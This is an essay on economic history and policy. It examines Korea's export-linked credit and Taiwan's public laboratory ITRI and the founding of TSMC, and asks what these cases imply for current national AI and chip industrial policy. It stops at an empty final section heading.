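# Lessons from East Asian developmental states for national AI industrial policy

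## What a developmental state is and why AI programmes look to it

A developmental state is a government that makes industrial growth its first aim and steers private firms towards it through a capable bureaucracy. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson popularised the term in 1982 to describe post-war Japan. Other scholars soon applied it to South Korea and Taiwan, which went from poor farming economies to exporters of ships, cars and semiconductors within about a generation. All three governments gave chosen industries cheap loans, protection from imports and help in acquiring foreign technology. Many other governments used similar policies in those decades with far worse results, and the literature on developmental states is largely an attempt to explain the difference.

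Interest in developmental states has revived because governments are again spending heavily on chosen industries, above all on semiconductor plants and artificial intelligence. Supporters of this spending often cite the East Asian record. Whether they are right to do so depends on what made the policies work there, and on whether developing AI is enough like making steel or chips for the same methods to work.

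### Industrial policy and infant industries

Industrial policy is state action meant to change which industries a country has. Its tools include subsidies, cheap credit, tariffs, public purchasing, research and training. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) point out in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* that it always involves a choice, because a government that promotes one activity passes over another, usually without announcing it. Economists defend it on several grounds. When a firm works out how to make something new, its rivals often learn from it for free, so private firms do too little of this work. Some investments are profitable only if others are made at the same time, such as a car plant and the factories that make its parts. Much public spending also cannot be neutral between industries, since a new port has to go somewhere and will help a steelworks next to it more than one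 inland.

The oldest argument of this kind concerns infant industries. Haggard, in *Developmental States*, finds it in Alexander Hamilton's 1791 report on American manufactures and in the German economist Friedrich List's work fifty years later. A new producer in a backward country has higher costs than an established foreign one. Its costs will fall with practice, but imports may drive it out of business first. The government therefore shelters it until it can compete unaided.

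A hypothetical new steel mill produces a million tonnes a year at $120 a tonne when the world price is $100, so it loses $20 million a year. After five years its costs fall to $90 a tonne, and from then on it earns $10 million a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the losses are worth about $87 million today and the later profits about $157 million, so a bank should be willing to finance the mill without government help. But if other domestic mills hire its engineers and copy its methods, and it keeps only a fifth of the gains, its share is worth about $31 million. No bank will then lend, and the country forgoes an industry that would have paid for itself. Knowledge that spreads to other firms can therefore justify protection, while early losses alone do not.

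Some historical evidence fits this argument. Napoleon's blockade of British trade, from 1806 to 1813, shielded some French regions better than others. Juhász and colleagues recount that the better-shielded regions developed mechanised cotton spinning and kept it after the blockade ended. Many of the first mills made mistakes, such as poor factory layouts, and later entrants benefited from those mistakes. The argument depends on this kind of knowledge spillover. North American shipbuilding offers weaker support. Yards with better protection moved from wooden to metal ships in the late nineteenth century, but there is little sign that they became competitive abroad.

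Most of the disagreement over industrial policy is about governments' ability to carry it out, rather than about this logic. Officials may not know which industries have such spillovers, and firms will lobby for support whether or not they deserve it. Juhász and colleagues reply that a government does not need to pick winners consistently, so long as it can stop supporting losers. The US Department of Energy used loan programmes to support both the solar firm Solyndra, which failed, and Tesla, which did not. Some failures are normal in any portfolio, but they do serious damage when a government cannot stop funding them.

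### The developmental state

Johnson and the scholars who followed him claimed that a few governments had found ways round these objections. His *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) is a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which set industrial priorities and coordinated the rest of government around them. Such a body is usually called a pilot agency. Johnson distinguished Japan from both Soviet-type planning and the American kind of state, which writes rules for markets and lets firms decide what to make.

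Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) made a related case for South Korea, stressing that the state lent to firms at artificially low rates and held them to performance standards in return. Robert Wade, in *Governing the Market* (1990), described how Taiwan's government steered investment through tax incentives, import controls, public enterprises and public laboratories. Peter Evans compared the computer industries of Korea, Brazil and India in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995). He thought the decisive factor was "embedded autonomy", meaning that officials were close enough to firms to learn from them and independent enough to refuse them.

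Johnson himself doubted that other countries could easily copy the model. Another state might adopt Japan's priorities without repeating Japan's history, he wrote, but "the dangers of institutional abstraction are as great as the potential advantages". He and most of his successors studied a few countries in depth, which shows how institutions fitted together but makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. Anyone who wants to borrow only some of them therefore needs other evidence.

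Three conditions recur in these books. Under export discipline, a firm's continued state support depends on its sales abroad. Performance-linked credit is favourable lending that grows, shrinks or ends according to a measured result. Insulated bureaucracies are agencies whose officials are hired on merit and can refuse a firm or a politician without losing their jobs.

Together these conditions address the standard objections. An official who cannot judge a firm's technology can still measure its exports, and foreign buyers have no reason to buy just to please the ministry. Officials can withdraw credit from firms that perform poorly, and their insulation protects them when they do. Both Korea and Taiwan used exports as a yardstick, but Korea relied mainly on subsidised credit and Taiwan on tax incentives, so performance-linked credit is more a Korean lesson than an East Asian one. Cherif,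 Hasanov and Xie (2026) note in *Building on a swamp* that Taiwan's planners avoided detailed production targets and judged their success by market signals such as exports, which are hard to falsify.

### South Korea and Taiwan from 1961 to 1987

South Korea's developmental state dates from the military coup of May 1961, which brought Park Chung-hee to power. His government took control of the commercial banks and set up the Economic Planning Board as its pilot agency. In 1964 and 1965 it devalued the currency and turned policy towards exports, then mostly textiles, footwear and other light goods, with low-interest export loans as a main inducement. In 1973 Park launched the Heavy and Chemical Industry drive (the HCI drive), which promoted steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals until 1979. The government financed it with policy loans, which are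 bank loans it directed to chosen uses at below-market interest. Much of the money went to the chaebol, large family-controlled business groups such as Hyundai and Samsung.

Discipline was uneven even then. In the 1970s Korean carmakers sold mainly to a protected home market, and Cherif and colleagues report that their profit rates were 30 per cent below the manufacturing average. Park was assassinated in 1979. In 1982 his successors began to require export targets from the carmakers and to reward or punish them based on the results. Car exports rose from about 20,000 that year to 576,000 in 1988. A 1981 agreement limiting Japanese car exports to the United States also helped, as Japanese makers moved to more expensive models and Korean firms took over the cheap end of the market. In June 1987 mass protests forced the regime to accept direct presidential elections.

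Taiwan was under martial law from 1949 to 1987. In the 1960s it was already exporting light manufactures, but it produced only about 2,000 science and engineering graduates a year, for a population of some 12 million, and its leaders took little interest in advanced technology. That changed after Chiang Ching-kuo became premier in 1972. The government founded a public laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), in 1973 and a new planning council in 1977. In 1979 it appointed a group of mostly foreign advisers, who effectively held a veto over technology policy, and in 1980 it opened a science park at Hsinchu. TSMC, the contract chipmaker that grew out of ITRI, was founded in 1987, the year martial law ended.

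Both classic records therefore come largely from authoritarian governments. According to Haggard, democratisation later called into question the state's independence, its close alliances with business and its control over labour.

### Chip plants and foundation models

Current policy mainly targets semiconductor manufacturing and foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Although the two have little in common as industrial projects, governments often pursue both under the heading of sovereign AI, meaning AI models, computing power or data that a country controls itself.

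A chip plant needs far more capital in one place than an AI model does. The advanced AI chip foundry in the European Union's latest plans would cost €30 billion, according to *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a note by the analyst firm TechInsights. India's entire national AI mission, which covers computing power, models and public language tools, comes to about $1.14 billion, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper on the concept. The leading American developers spend many times that, so India's budget can pay for a working model but not necessarily a competitive one. Models also go out of date sooner than plants. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and reached volume production there around the end of 2024, but such a plant can earn money for decades. A developer that already has the computers can train a model in months, and a better one may replace it within the year.

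Chipmaking and AI also need different skills. Running a chip plant takes thousands of technicians and process engineers, who learn most of what they know on the production line. In the 1980s ITRI alone employed more than 4,000 electronics specialists. A few hundred people or fewer can build a foundation model, and they can learn much of the method from published research and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The scarce input for AI is computing power, which most countries have to import.

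The difference in customers matters most for the East Asian comparison. A contract chipmaker sells to design firms around the world, which test its process before ordering. Such a business naturally sells abroad, and a government can judge it by those sales, much as Korea's planners judged carmakers by their exports. A national model competes with foreign models at home from the first day, because anyone with an internet connection can use those models. Its surest buyers are often the ministries and public services of the government that paid for it, and their orders are weak evidence that it is good.

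### Current programmes

The United States has put most of its public money for AI industrial policy into chip plants. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52 billion, of which the Department of Commerce administers $50 billion, according to NIST's *Funding Updates*. By August 2026 the department had made awards to 49 projects at 24 companies, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. In the European Union, the first Chips Act helped to mobilise more than €52 billion of public and private investment, according to *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) from the industry association AENEAS. The Commission announced a successor in June 2026 in its *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0*. TechInsights gives the investment goal as €120 billion by 2035, but Science|Business reported that the Commission had not yet indicated how much funding it would provide. *From strategic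 upgrading to sovereign AI* (Buzna, 2026) lists a $65 billion Japanese package for data centres, supercomputers and chip plants, a $22.6 billion Korean package, and $3 billion over three years in Taiwan. South Korea has also confirmed the purchase of 260,000 Nvidia AI processors, according to *All In* (2026) from IVA, a Swedish engineering academy. Saudi Arabia has founded a state-backed AI company, HUMAIN. China vastly outspends other advanced economies on industrial policy, according to CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*. These totals can't reliably rank the countries because they mix grants, loans, tax relief and private pledges.

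### What may carry over

Buzna explicitly links sovereign AI to the developmental state. He argues that it now plays the role that steel, petrochemicals and semiconductors once played for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that a renewed sense of external threat may again push their governments to act. This parallel concerns motive, and a government with the same reason to act as Park Chung-hee can still lack a method that works.

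Opinion on the method divides roughly four ways. Cherif and colleagues hold that discipline carries over. They attribute the East Asian successes to an ambitious choice of sectors, exports and competition with accountability, all under a strong lead agency, and think the particular tool matters so little that direct subsidies may not be necessary. Others emphasise the public laboratories that took in foreign technology and passed it to firms. *Industrial Innovation Policies in the Republic of Korea* (Jang, 2026) gives much of the credit to this kind of coordinated technological learning, combined with the capacity to carry a policy through.

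A more sceptical view is that the conditions were unique. Haggard observes that the high-growth economies were allies of the United States while it was opening up world trade, and could free-ride on the result. Jang thinks late industrialisers can adapt the Korean model, but concedes that they now face far tighter rules on trade, investment and intellectual property than Korea did.

The remaining view accepts that the policies worked but holds that AI is a different kind of target. South Korea could catch up in steel and ships because the technology already existed elsewhere and changed slowly enough to master. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across every layer of AI, from chips to applications. It sees their most realistic opening in physical and industrial AI, where they can use their existing strengths in manufacturing.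 On this view, South Korea's factories may be a better starting point for its AI policy than an attempt to rival the leading American models.

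## The case for discipline: how Korea tied cheap credit to exports

The view that discipline carries over rests mainly on South Korea. Its proponents accept that the Korean government distorted markets on a large scale, but credit its success to the results it demanded from the firms that benefited. Amsden (1989), in *Asia's Next Giant*, gave the fullest account. She argued that every country that industrialised late by borrowing technology, including Brazil, India and Turkey, had to subsidise its manufacturers, because low wages did not make up for low productivity. Her test case was cotton textiles, where a poor country with cheap labour should do well without help. Yet in the late 1960s the labour cost of a bale of cotton was about the same in Korea as in Japan, and Amsden thought other costs probably favoured Japan.

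On her account, Korea differed from other late industrialisers in requiring firms to do something in return for subsidies. Firms that borrowed at interest rates below inflation had to put the money into production rather than speculation, and firms that sold in a protected home market also had to export. Turkey and India mostly gave subsidies without such conditions. A paper from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, calls the Korean practice the principle of reciprocity. It argues that World Trade Organization rules still allow governments to attach conditions to subsidies, but leave them less room to use export targets.

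Amsden divided discipline into punishing poor performers and rewarding only good ones. As examples of punishment, she pointed to firms that the government had allowed to fail. Shinjin had a larger share of the Korean car market than Hyundai in the 1960s, but it could not survive the oil shock of the 1970s and competition from Hyundai's Pony. The government, which owned the banks, transferred Shinjin's holdings to Daewoo. The largest cement producer went bankrupt after trying to improve an old technology instead of switching to a new one, and its plants went to a group owned by an elder of the ruling party. The penalty evidently fell on owners, who could lose their firms, while officials kept the factories running and often chose political friends to take over.

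The evidence on rewards is harder to interpret. The same few business groups received support repeatedly, so Amsden had to show that they had earned it. She studied about thirty-five enterprises, judging how well they ran their factories by measures such as reject rates and wasted materials, and found that most did well. This is good evidence that state support did not make these firms lazy, but weaker evidence that the fear of losing support made them efficient, because she had no comparable group of Korean firms that received the same subsidies without conditions.

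The journalist Joe Studwell, who wrote *How Asia Works*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing countries. In an interview with Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he contrasted Hyundai with Malaysia's national carmaker, Proton, and Indonesia's aircraft maker, IPTN. Proton and IPTN faced no export discipline and performed poorly, although he thinks their countries learned something from them. Like Juhász and colleagues, he thinks governments succeed by cutting off losers, which he would identify by their profits and exports. He accepts that industrial policy wastes a lot of money, but thinks the waste is tolerable when a country is far behind the technological frontier, because such a country can see what it has to learn. A country trying to work at the frontier can't rely on that argument.

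Amsden thought cheap credit was essential, while Cherif and colleagues regard subsidies as dispensable. Wade argued more cautiously, in the conclusion to *Governing the Market*, that government steering was too important to leave out of any explanation of Taiwan, Korea and Japan. He thought the case for other countries copying it depended on whether the world economy was still as open to new exporters, whether the policies had a general economic rationale, and whether governments could improve their administration enough to run them.

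### The export drive, 1964 to 1972

Park's government turned to exports because it was running out of dollars. Foreign reserves fell from $205 million to $107 million in the nine months to September 1962. The government improvised its first responses, according to a history by Il SaKong and Youngsun Koh reproduced in the online archive K-Developedia. From January 1963, for example, exporters could import goods up to the value of their exports. In May 1964 the government devalued the won from 130 to about 255 to the dollar, and over the next year it replaced most of the improvised measures with a standing system.

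Each exporting firm forecast its sales for the coming year, and the government added the forecasts together to set a national target. Left to themselves, firms would have had good reason to forecast low and then beat their forecasts. But officials bargained with them over the figures, as Amsden wrote in *East Asia's Challenge* (1990), an essay for The American Prospect, and the resulting targets were demanding.

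President Park then chaired a monthly meeting to compare exports with the target. According to K-Developedia's *Trade and exchange rate policy*, ministers, the governor of the central bank, the chief executives of the commercial banks and the chairmen of leading export firms attended, which put exporters in the same room as the people who could solve their problems. That account dates the meetings from 1965, but Han and Kang (2014), in *Policy Implementation and Governance during the Era of the High Economic Growth*, put the first in January 1966, a year after Park began regular monthly meetings on the general economy. Studwell adds that firms had to file monthly export returns, so shortfalls came to light quickly.

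The main reward for exporting was cheap credit. An exporter took a letter of credit, a promise of payment from the foreign buyer's bank, to a Korean bank, which automatically lent against it. In 1965 the government raised the ordinary bank lending rate to 26 per cent and left the export rate alone. Exporters paid 6 per cent in the following years (Frank, Kim and Westphal, *Further Efforts at Liberalization*, 1975). SaKong and Koh put the gap at 17 percentage points for 1966 to 1972, a period that ended with cuts in ordinary rates. Wholesale prices were rising by about 8 per cent a year in the late 1960s, so exporters repaid less in real terms than they had borrowed. From 1965 an exporter could also issue a local letter of credit to a Korean supplier, who then qualified for the same loans.

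From 1969, officials also sorted exporters each year into four classes, marked by blue, white, yellow and red cards. The best performers did not have to put up collateral for import duties, faced lighter tax inspection and had preferential access to foreign currency for their business abroad. Firms that opened a new market could obtain a monopoly over it, and the government granted monopolies for artificial eyelashes sold to western Europe and oak leaves sold to Japan.

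Firms could lose these privileges. To hold an importer's licence, a firm had to export at least $30,000 a year in 1964, $100,000 in 1966, $200,000 in 1969 and $300,000 in 1970, so a firm could lose its licence even if its exports held steady. Officials could also penalise firms informally, for example by auditing their taxes closely or refusing to renew their loans.

### What a missed target cost

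A hypothetical clothing firm exports $1 million of goods in 1969. Under that year's rules it can borrow 200 won for every dollar of orders, or about 69 cents at the official exchange rate of 288 won to the dollar, so it borrows $694,000 over the year. Each loan lasts 120 days, or a third of a year, so interest comes to about $14,000 at the export rate of 6 per cent, compared with about $60,000 at the ordinary rate of 26 per cent. The export rate saves the firm $46,000, or 4.6 cents on every dollar of sales. If its profit is 5 per cent of sales, or $50,000, nearly all of it depends on cheap credit.

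The clothing firm's saving of 13 won per dollar exported seems realistic. Frank and colleagues estimate the interest subsidy on all exports in 1969 at 9.7 billion won, or about 15 won per dollar.

Now suppose the firm agreed to a target of $1 million but exports only $700,000 and sells the remaining clothes at home. It has to finance those clothes at the ordinary rate, which costs an extra $14,000. This penalty is automatic, because without a foreign order there is no letter of credit to borrow against. Other losses depend on officials and banks. Exporters could borrow 90 per cent of the price of imported machinery at 12 per cent for three to five years. If the firm wants $200,000 of machines and has to borrow at 26 per cent instead, it pays another $25,000 in the first year, ignoring any exchange-rate losses on the cheaper loan. The two penalties total $39,000, more than three-quarters of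 its expected profit. The firm might also be unable to get a loan at all, since even at 26 per cent Korean businesses wanted to borrow more than the banks would lend.

Cheap credit made up only 17 of the 86.5 won in measured export subsidies per dollar exported in 1970. The largest item was exemption from import duties on materials and equipment, which mostly spared Korean exporters a tax that their foreign competitors did not pay.

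The total reward for exporting also barely changed. Frank and colleagues added the subsidies to the exchange rate and adjusted the sum for inflation in Korea and its main trading partners. In 1965 prices, an exporter received about 305 won per dollar earned in 1964 and 307 won in 1970. Exports rose more than sevenfold over that period, from $119 million to $882 million. The growing subsidies mainly offset inflation, which was eroding the value of export earnings. So a rising reward can't explain the boom, though a steady one may have sustained it. Advocates of discipline would point to the targets and the monthly pressure. SaKong and Koh also cite the view that the exchange-rate reform ended easier ways of getting rich, such as privileged access to foreign currency.

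### Why exports were a good test

A government that subsidises a firm needs to know whether the firm is becoming competitive, and the firm has reason to exaggerate. According to Studwell, entrepreneurs who face no export requirement typically assemble imported parts behind a tariff wall, sell the product at home and invest the profits abroad. Foreign orders are much harder to fake. A retailer in New York can buy shirts from several countries, so an order from Korea means that the Korean price, quality and delivery time compare well with the alternatives. Bribing the buyers of dozens of foreign companies would also cost more than bribing one official in Seoul. Exports leave records at customs and at the bank that receives the payment, so a firm that invented a sale would have to find the dollars somewhere else.

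The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) adds that firms learn from exporting, because foreign buyers often demand higher standards than buyers at home. It also points out that banks left to themselves tend to prefer borrowers who sell at home, because the banks know less about foreign markets. Korea's rules pushed lending toward exporters instead.

A firm can nevertheless raise its exports by selling at a loss, and a survey that Amsden reproduces suggests that this happened. It asked 105 Korean firms what effect their export targets had. In 1976, 37 per cent of the answers said the target had speeded up the growth of production, and 10 per cent said it had made no difference. The other 53 per cent described some harm. Firms had moved sales from the home market to exports, cut prices, taken on inexperienced staff or exported at a loss. Amsden concludes that coercion, as well as subsidy,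 drove Korean exports, and that the government made up firms' losses by keeping imports out, which let them charge more at home.

Profits from a protected home market make exports a weaker test of whether a firm is competitive. Studwell argues that a firm obliged to export, for example, 30 per cent of its output cannot sell at a loss for long without going bankrupt, but that depends on what it earns on the other 70 per cent. If it loses 10 per cent on exports and makes 10 per cent at home, it still earns 4 per cent overall and can carry on indefinitely. Korea limited home profits to some extent with price ceilings on products from nylon stockings to cars and steel. Export figures were still most informative where protection at home was modest or where firms exported most of what they made.

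### Rules, rewards and referees

World Bank economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, drew a general theory from such practices. Firms in a new industry gain from sharing information and planning their investments together, but firms that cooperate may also fix prices, become inefficient or lobby together for favours. Their solution is a contest in which firms cooperate in some respects while competing for something valuable that the state controls, such as credit, foreign currency or a licence to build.

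A contest needs a reward large enough to attract many firms and make them work for it, rules, announced in advance, for how firms earn or lose it, and a competent, impartial referee. The World Bank compares this to organising games at a children's party, which takes more effort than leaving the children to play by themselves but can produce a better party.

Export credit satisfied these conditions with little effort from officials. The rule was simple, because a firm qualified by showing an export order. The bank had reason to referee honestly, since it would be repaid only if the firm filled the order. It was harder to police how firms used the money, and some diverted export loans into more profitable investments at home.

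Korea later tried a more ambitious version in the HCI drive, whose measured effects economists still dispute. The chaebol bid for exclusive licences to build large plants, and each industry had a timetable for reaching international cost levels. A new shipyard or machinery works had nothing to export at first, so the government tied the plant's credit to exports of the group's other products.

The Korean government could be swayed by lobbying. In 1967 the finance ministry proposed a simpler tariff with lower rates. Many exporters opposed it because they profited from exemptions and from wastage allowances, which let them import more materials than they needed and sell the surplus at home. In 1968 the allowances were worth 4.6 per cent of the official exchange rate on the average export, and 17 to 21 per cent on woollen fabrics and footwear. Exporters lobbied through the commerce ministry,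 and business groups staged a sit-down protest in the finance ministry's offices. The reform that followed changed little. Lobbying raised the rewards for exporting, but firms still had to export to collect them. The government cut several of the incentives in 1972 and 1973, after devaluations had made exporting more profitable.

Other governments found contests harder to run. Taiwan used simple export contests but avoided Korea's more elaborate ones, perhaps because it had too many small firms to supervise. The World Bank reports that non-export contests in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had vague rules or came under the control of the participating firms. Its president, Lewis Preston, wrote in the report's foreword that countries outside the region had not used contests successfully. Stiglitz, in *Some Lessons from the East Asian Miracle* (1996), credited the region's success to several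 policies working together. If he is right, a government that copies only the contests should expect less from them.

### Korean carmakers with and without export targets

The car industry offers a comparison within one country, because carmakers had state support both before and after the export targets of 1982.

Cherif and colleagues argue that the targets came late because of a dispute inside the government. In the 1970s the Economic Planning Board wanted carmakers to compete internationally. President Park cared more about building up heavy industry at home, and put Oh Won-chul, a commerce ministry official who believed in state-led industrialisation, in charge of the sector. The carmakers received subsidies and loans with interest rates below inflation. Amsden recalls that for 25 years there were no foreign cars on Korean roads and no Korean cars on foreign roads. The government trusted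 Korean manufacturers so little that it banned them from making parts that affected safety.

In 1980 the planning board reported that protection had led to high prices and poor quality. That year an oil shock cut demand, and Hyundai, Daewoo and Kia all came close to bankruptcy. A state research institute concluded that the companies needed to produce on a much larger scale, which meant selling abroad, especially in the United States. Park's successor sided with the planning board, and the export targets followed.

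| Year | Cars produced | Cars exported | Share exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 133,084 | 26,283 | 20% |
| 1982 | 162,590 | 20,284 | 12% |
| 1983 | 221,019 | 24,510 | 11% |
| 1984 | 265,361 | 52,350 | 20% |
| 1985 | 378,361 | 123,110 | 33% |
| 1986 | 601,546 | 306,369 | 51% |
| 1987 | 979,739 | 546,310 | 56% |
| 1988 | 1,083,655 | 576,134 | 53% |

The figures, which Cherif and colleagues take from the Korean carmakers' association, mostly fit the discipline view. Exports were lower in 1982 and 1983 than in 1981, so the targets took at least two years to show results. Car sales within Korea also grew, from about 107,000 in 1981 to about 508,000 in 1988. Exports therefore account for a little under three-fifths of production growth, and rising demand in Korea accounts for the rest.

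Other things changed at the same time. A 1981 agreement limited Japanese car exports to the United States, and between 1985 and 1987 the dollar fell sharply against the yen, making Japanese cars more expensive for Americans. Korean firms also entered the 1980s with skills they had acquired behind the tariff wall. Hyundai had hired a former managing director of British Leyland, worked with Italian firms on design and obtained engine technology from Mitsubishi. Most scholars infer that the protected decade was a necessary stage. Cherif and colleagues disagree, but the Korean case can't settle this, because no Korean carmaker tried exporting on a large scale without protection first. Export pressure did not always produce a car industry either. Taiwan pushed its firms to export, but its attempt to follow Korea and Japan into car assembly and exports was failing when it changed course, according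 to the *Roundtable on Rick Doner, Gregory Noble and John Ravenhill*, a discussion of a book on the region's car industries.

The Korean state also decided which firms could compete. In 1981 it forced Kia out of passenger cars because it thought the market too small for three makers. The concern was reasonable, since three firms sharing that year's output equally would have made about 44,000 cars each. In 1989 the state blocked Samsung from entering through a joint venture with Chrysler, arguing that another competitor would harm the industry, and Samsung had to wait until 1994. But by 1989 Korea was making more than a million cars a year, so the market's size was a much weaker reason to keep a firm out.

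Japan's experience suggests that keeping new firms out of an industry can be costly. According to the World Bank, Honda moved into cars when Japanese officials thought the industry already had enough firms, and the government's tolerance of the move brought large benefits.

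## The case for public laboratories: how Taiwan started its chip industry

Korea's method needed large firms that could borrow heavily and export in bulk. Taiwan had few private firms of that size, and in the 1970s none would risk money on semiconductors. The government therefore had a public laboratory learn the technology, then turned parts of the laboratory into companies. Admirers of this approach think a country that is catching up lacks knowledge more than credit, and that the state should supply that knowledge to new firms. The US National Research Council's *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013), a study of public support for industry, calls the creation of this laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), perhaps the most important milestone in Taiwan's industrialisation.

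Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*, a magazine essay, explains why giving firms knowledge may be safer than giving them money. A tariff or subsidy enriches a firm whether or not it improves, so the government has to enforce conditions on firms that may have powerful friends. Plans for a chip plant, by contrast, are worth nothing to a firm that never builds the plant. If this is right, firms that receive technology from a public laboratory need less policing than those that received Korea's export loans. The argument is weaker when the laboratory also hands over a finished factory, as Taiwan's did.

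### Buying a technology and learning to use it

Sun Yun-suan, the minister of economic affairs, created ITRI in 1973 by merging three state research centres for chemicals, metals and mining. It started with 400 employees, ten of whom had doctorates, and a budget of about NT$210 million, or roughly US$5.5 million at the time. Sun insisted that it answer to his ministry rather than the national science council, so that its superiors would judge it by how useful it was to industry.

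In 1974 Sun and six other men met in a Taipei breakfast shop to plan a chip industry. One of them, Pan Wen-yuan, had directed a laboratory at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), then a leading chipmaker, and proposed licensing an American process. Sun agreed to spend $10 million over four years, nearly twice ITRI's first budget. According to ISDP (2025), a Swedish policy institute, Pan then formed a Technical Advisory Committee of Taiwanese researchers and executives working in the United States, and ITRI set up the electronics laboratory that became known as ERSO.

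According to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024), some officials and Chinese-American engineers thought the government should create good conditions for innovation and leave making and selling chips to others. The committee and ITRI went ahead with the plan anyway. They turned down the easier option of a ready-made plant because they wanted ITRI's own engineers to master every step of production.

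ITRI signed the licence on 5 March 1976 and sent 19 young engineers to RCA the next month, according to the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*, a profile of one of the project's leaders. They trained for a year, with one group studying chip design in New Jersey and others learning process improvement in Ohio, quality control in California and equipment management in Florida. Several later ran Taiwan's largest chip companies.

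The process they learned made chips with features 7.5 microns wide, when advanced computers needed chips with 3-micron features. ITRI chose the older process because it was easier to run and good enough for electronic watches, which were selling fast. Its demonstration factory opened in 1977. Within six months 70 per cent of its chips worked, compared with 50 per cent at RCA's own plants, and in 1978 Taiwan made more than a million chips.

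Asterisk contrasts this with France's Plan Calcul, which tried at about the same time to build a competitive rival to IBM in advanced computers but failed despite large subsidies. The essay attributes the failure to national pride and the lack of an electronics industry to build on. National pride is the more convincing explanation, because France already had substantial electronics firms.

### Foreign advisers

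The advisers the government appointed in 1979, who had a near-veto over technology policy, made up a second body, the Science and Technology Advisory Group. Cherif and colleagues describe them as almost entirely foreigners of non-Chinese descent. The National Research Council says that Pat Haggerty, a former head of Texas Instruments, and B.O. Evans, a former IBM executive, led the group, but that overseas Chinese dominated the technical review boards under them. Both descriptions can be true if Americans set the direction and overseas Chinese engineers judged the projects.

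Such advisers knew the technology and had no Taiwanese company to protect, but they could still be wrong. In 1982 the government made biotechnology a priority on the group's advice, and thirty years later the National Research Council doubted that the modest results had justified the cost. The veto also does not explain the decision to enter chipmaking, because ITRI had signed with RCA three years before the group existed. The expatriates on Pan's committee deserve more of the credit for that decision.

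### From laboratory to company

A laboratory could not raise the money or handle the sales that large-scale production required, so in 1980 ITRI created United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and gave it the demonstration plant, the process instructions and key engineers. Because Taiwan had no venture capital industry, an investment company that ITRI had set up the year before supplied some of the capital. By 1985 UMC was the most profitable company in Taiwan.

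ITRI also passed on knowledge through departing staff. Graduates could do their compulsory military service by working at ITRI for four years, which brought in about 400 engineers a year, or up to 1,600 at any one time. ITRI aimed for 15 per cent of its staff to leave each year, and about 85 per cent of leavers joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, around 40 per cent of managers in the Hsinchu science park had worked at ITRI. However, the National Research Council describes the high turnover as a continual challenge for ITRI's managers.

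The most important of the new companies began when the minister K.T. Li asked Morris Chang to start a semiconductor company. Chang had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before he became ITRI's president in 1985. In SEMI's *Oral History Interview*, recorded in 2007, he recalls that Li made the request within weeks of his becoming president and gave him about four days to present a plan. Chang began by listing Taiwan's strengths and found only one possibility, manufacturing. Taiwan had little strength in research, chip design or marketing, and almost no intellectual property.

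Chang therefore proposed a company that would make only other firms' designs. It would need no designers and a smaller sales force, and it would largely avoid patent disputes, which in those years mostly concerned circuit designs. He called the plan "the least evil" choice. Its obvious flaw was that almost every chip company made its own chips, and would hire an outside manufacturer only when it ran short of capacity or to make products that were losing money. Chang hoped instead to serve new companies. He had known many designers who wanted to start their own but could not raise the money for a plant, and with a contract manufacturer they would not need one.

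Few investors believed Chang. According to the industry website SemiWiki, Intel and Texas Instruments declined, and only the Dutch electronics company Philips agreed, paying $58 million for 27.5 per cent of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The Taiwanese state provided 48 per cent and private investors the rest. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, gives nearly the same split in its account of an early talk about TSMC's finances. Chang confirms that Philips was the only significant willing investor but gives no percentages. If every investor paid the same price, TSMC started with about $211 million. The state's share was about $101 million, ten times the budget of the original chip project, so Taiwan's approach also required a good deal of public capital.

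Unlike a cheap loan, shares gave the public part of the gains. The state's National Development Fund and a sister fund it absorbed had received NT$27.6 billion of public money. By the end of 2012 they had paid NT$232.8 billion to the treasury and still had net assets of NT$272.5 billion. These sums cover all the funds' investments, including petrochemicals, so they do not show the return on chips alone.

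Philips gave TSMC technology it needed, as well as money. Chang estimated that RCA's process was about one generation behind the best American technology when ITRI bought it, and that ITRI's version was two and a half generations behind by 1987. He thought a laboratory without a commercial business could not keep up with companies such as Intel. ITRI had trained people to run a chip plant, but after twelve years it still could not supply a modern process by itself.

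### What the customers tested

TSMC had no products of its own to sell behind a tariff wall, so its customers tested it much as foreign buyers tested Korea's exporters. From 1987 to 1991 it relied mainly on work that large chip companies did not want, plus orders from a few small design firms, at first in Taiwan and later in the United States. Most independent design firms at the time used Japanese manufacturers, which they trusted more and whose technology they thought was better. TSMC lost money in 1987 and again in 1990.

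Strict discipline, such as withdrawing support from any firm with two losses in its first four years, might have closed TSMC just before its market appeared. Starting in 1991, the number of design firms grew from fewer than a hundred to about a thousand by 2007, according to Chang. By then they had annual revenues of $50 billion, according to the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007). The state had invested in a company whose customers mostly did not yet exist, and Chang admits that he had only hoped for them. Other governments can copy TSMC's ownership structure, but they can't count on the same luck with customers.

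Once the market existed, foundries (contract chipmakers) and their foreign clients were equal partners, according to Douglas Fuller's *Globalization for Nation Building* (2002), each dependent on the other's technology. A foreign designer could not easily replace TSMC, so selling to foreigners did not leave Taiwan at the bottom of someone else's supply chain. In Fuller's account, Taiwan's personal computer industry received similar support but had a somewhat different outcome.

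### Who paid, and who objected

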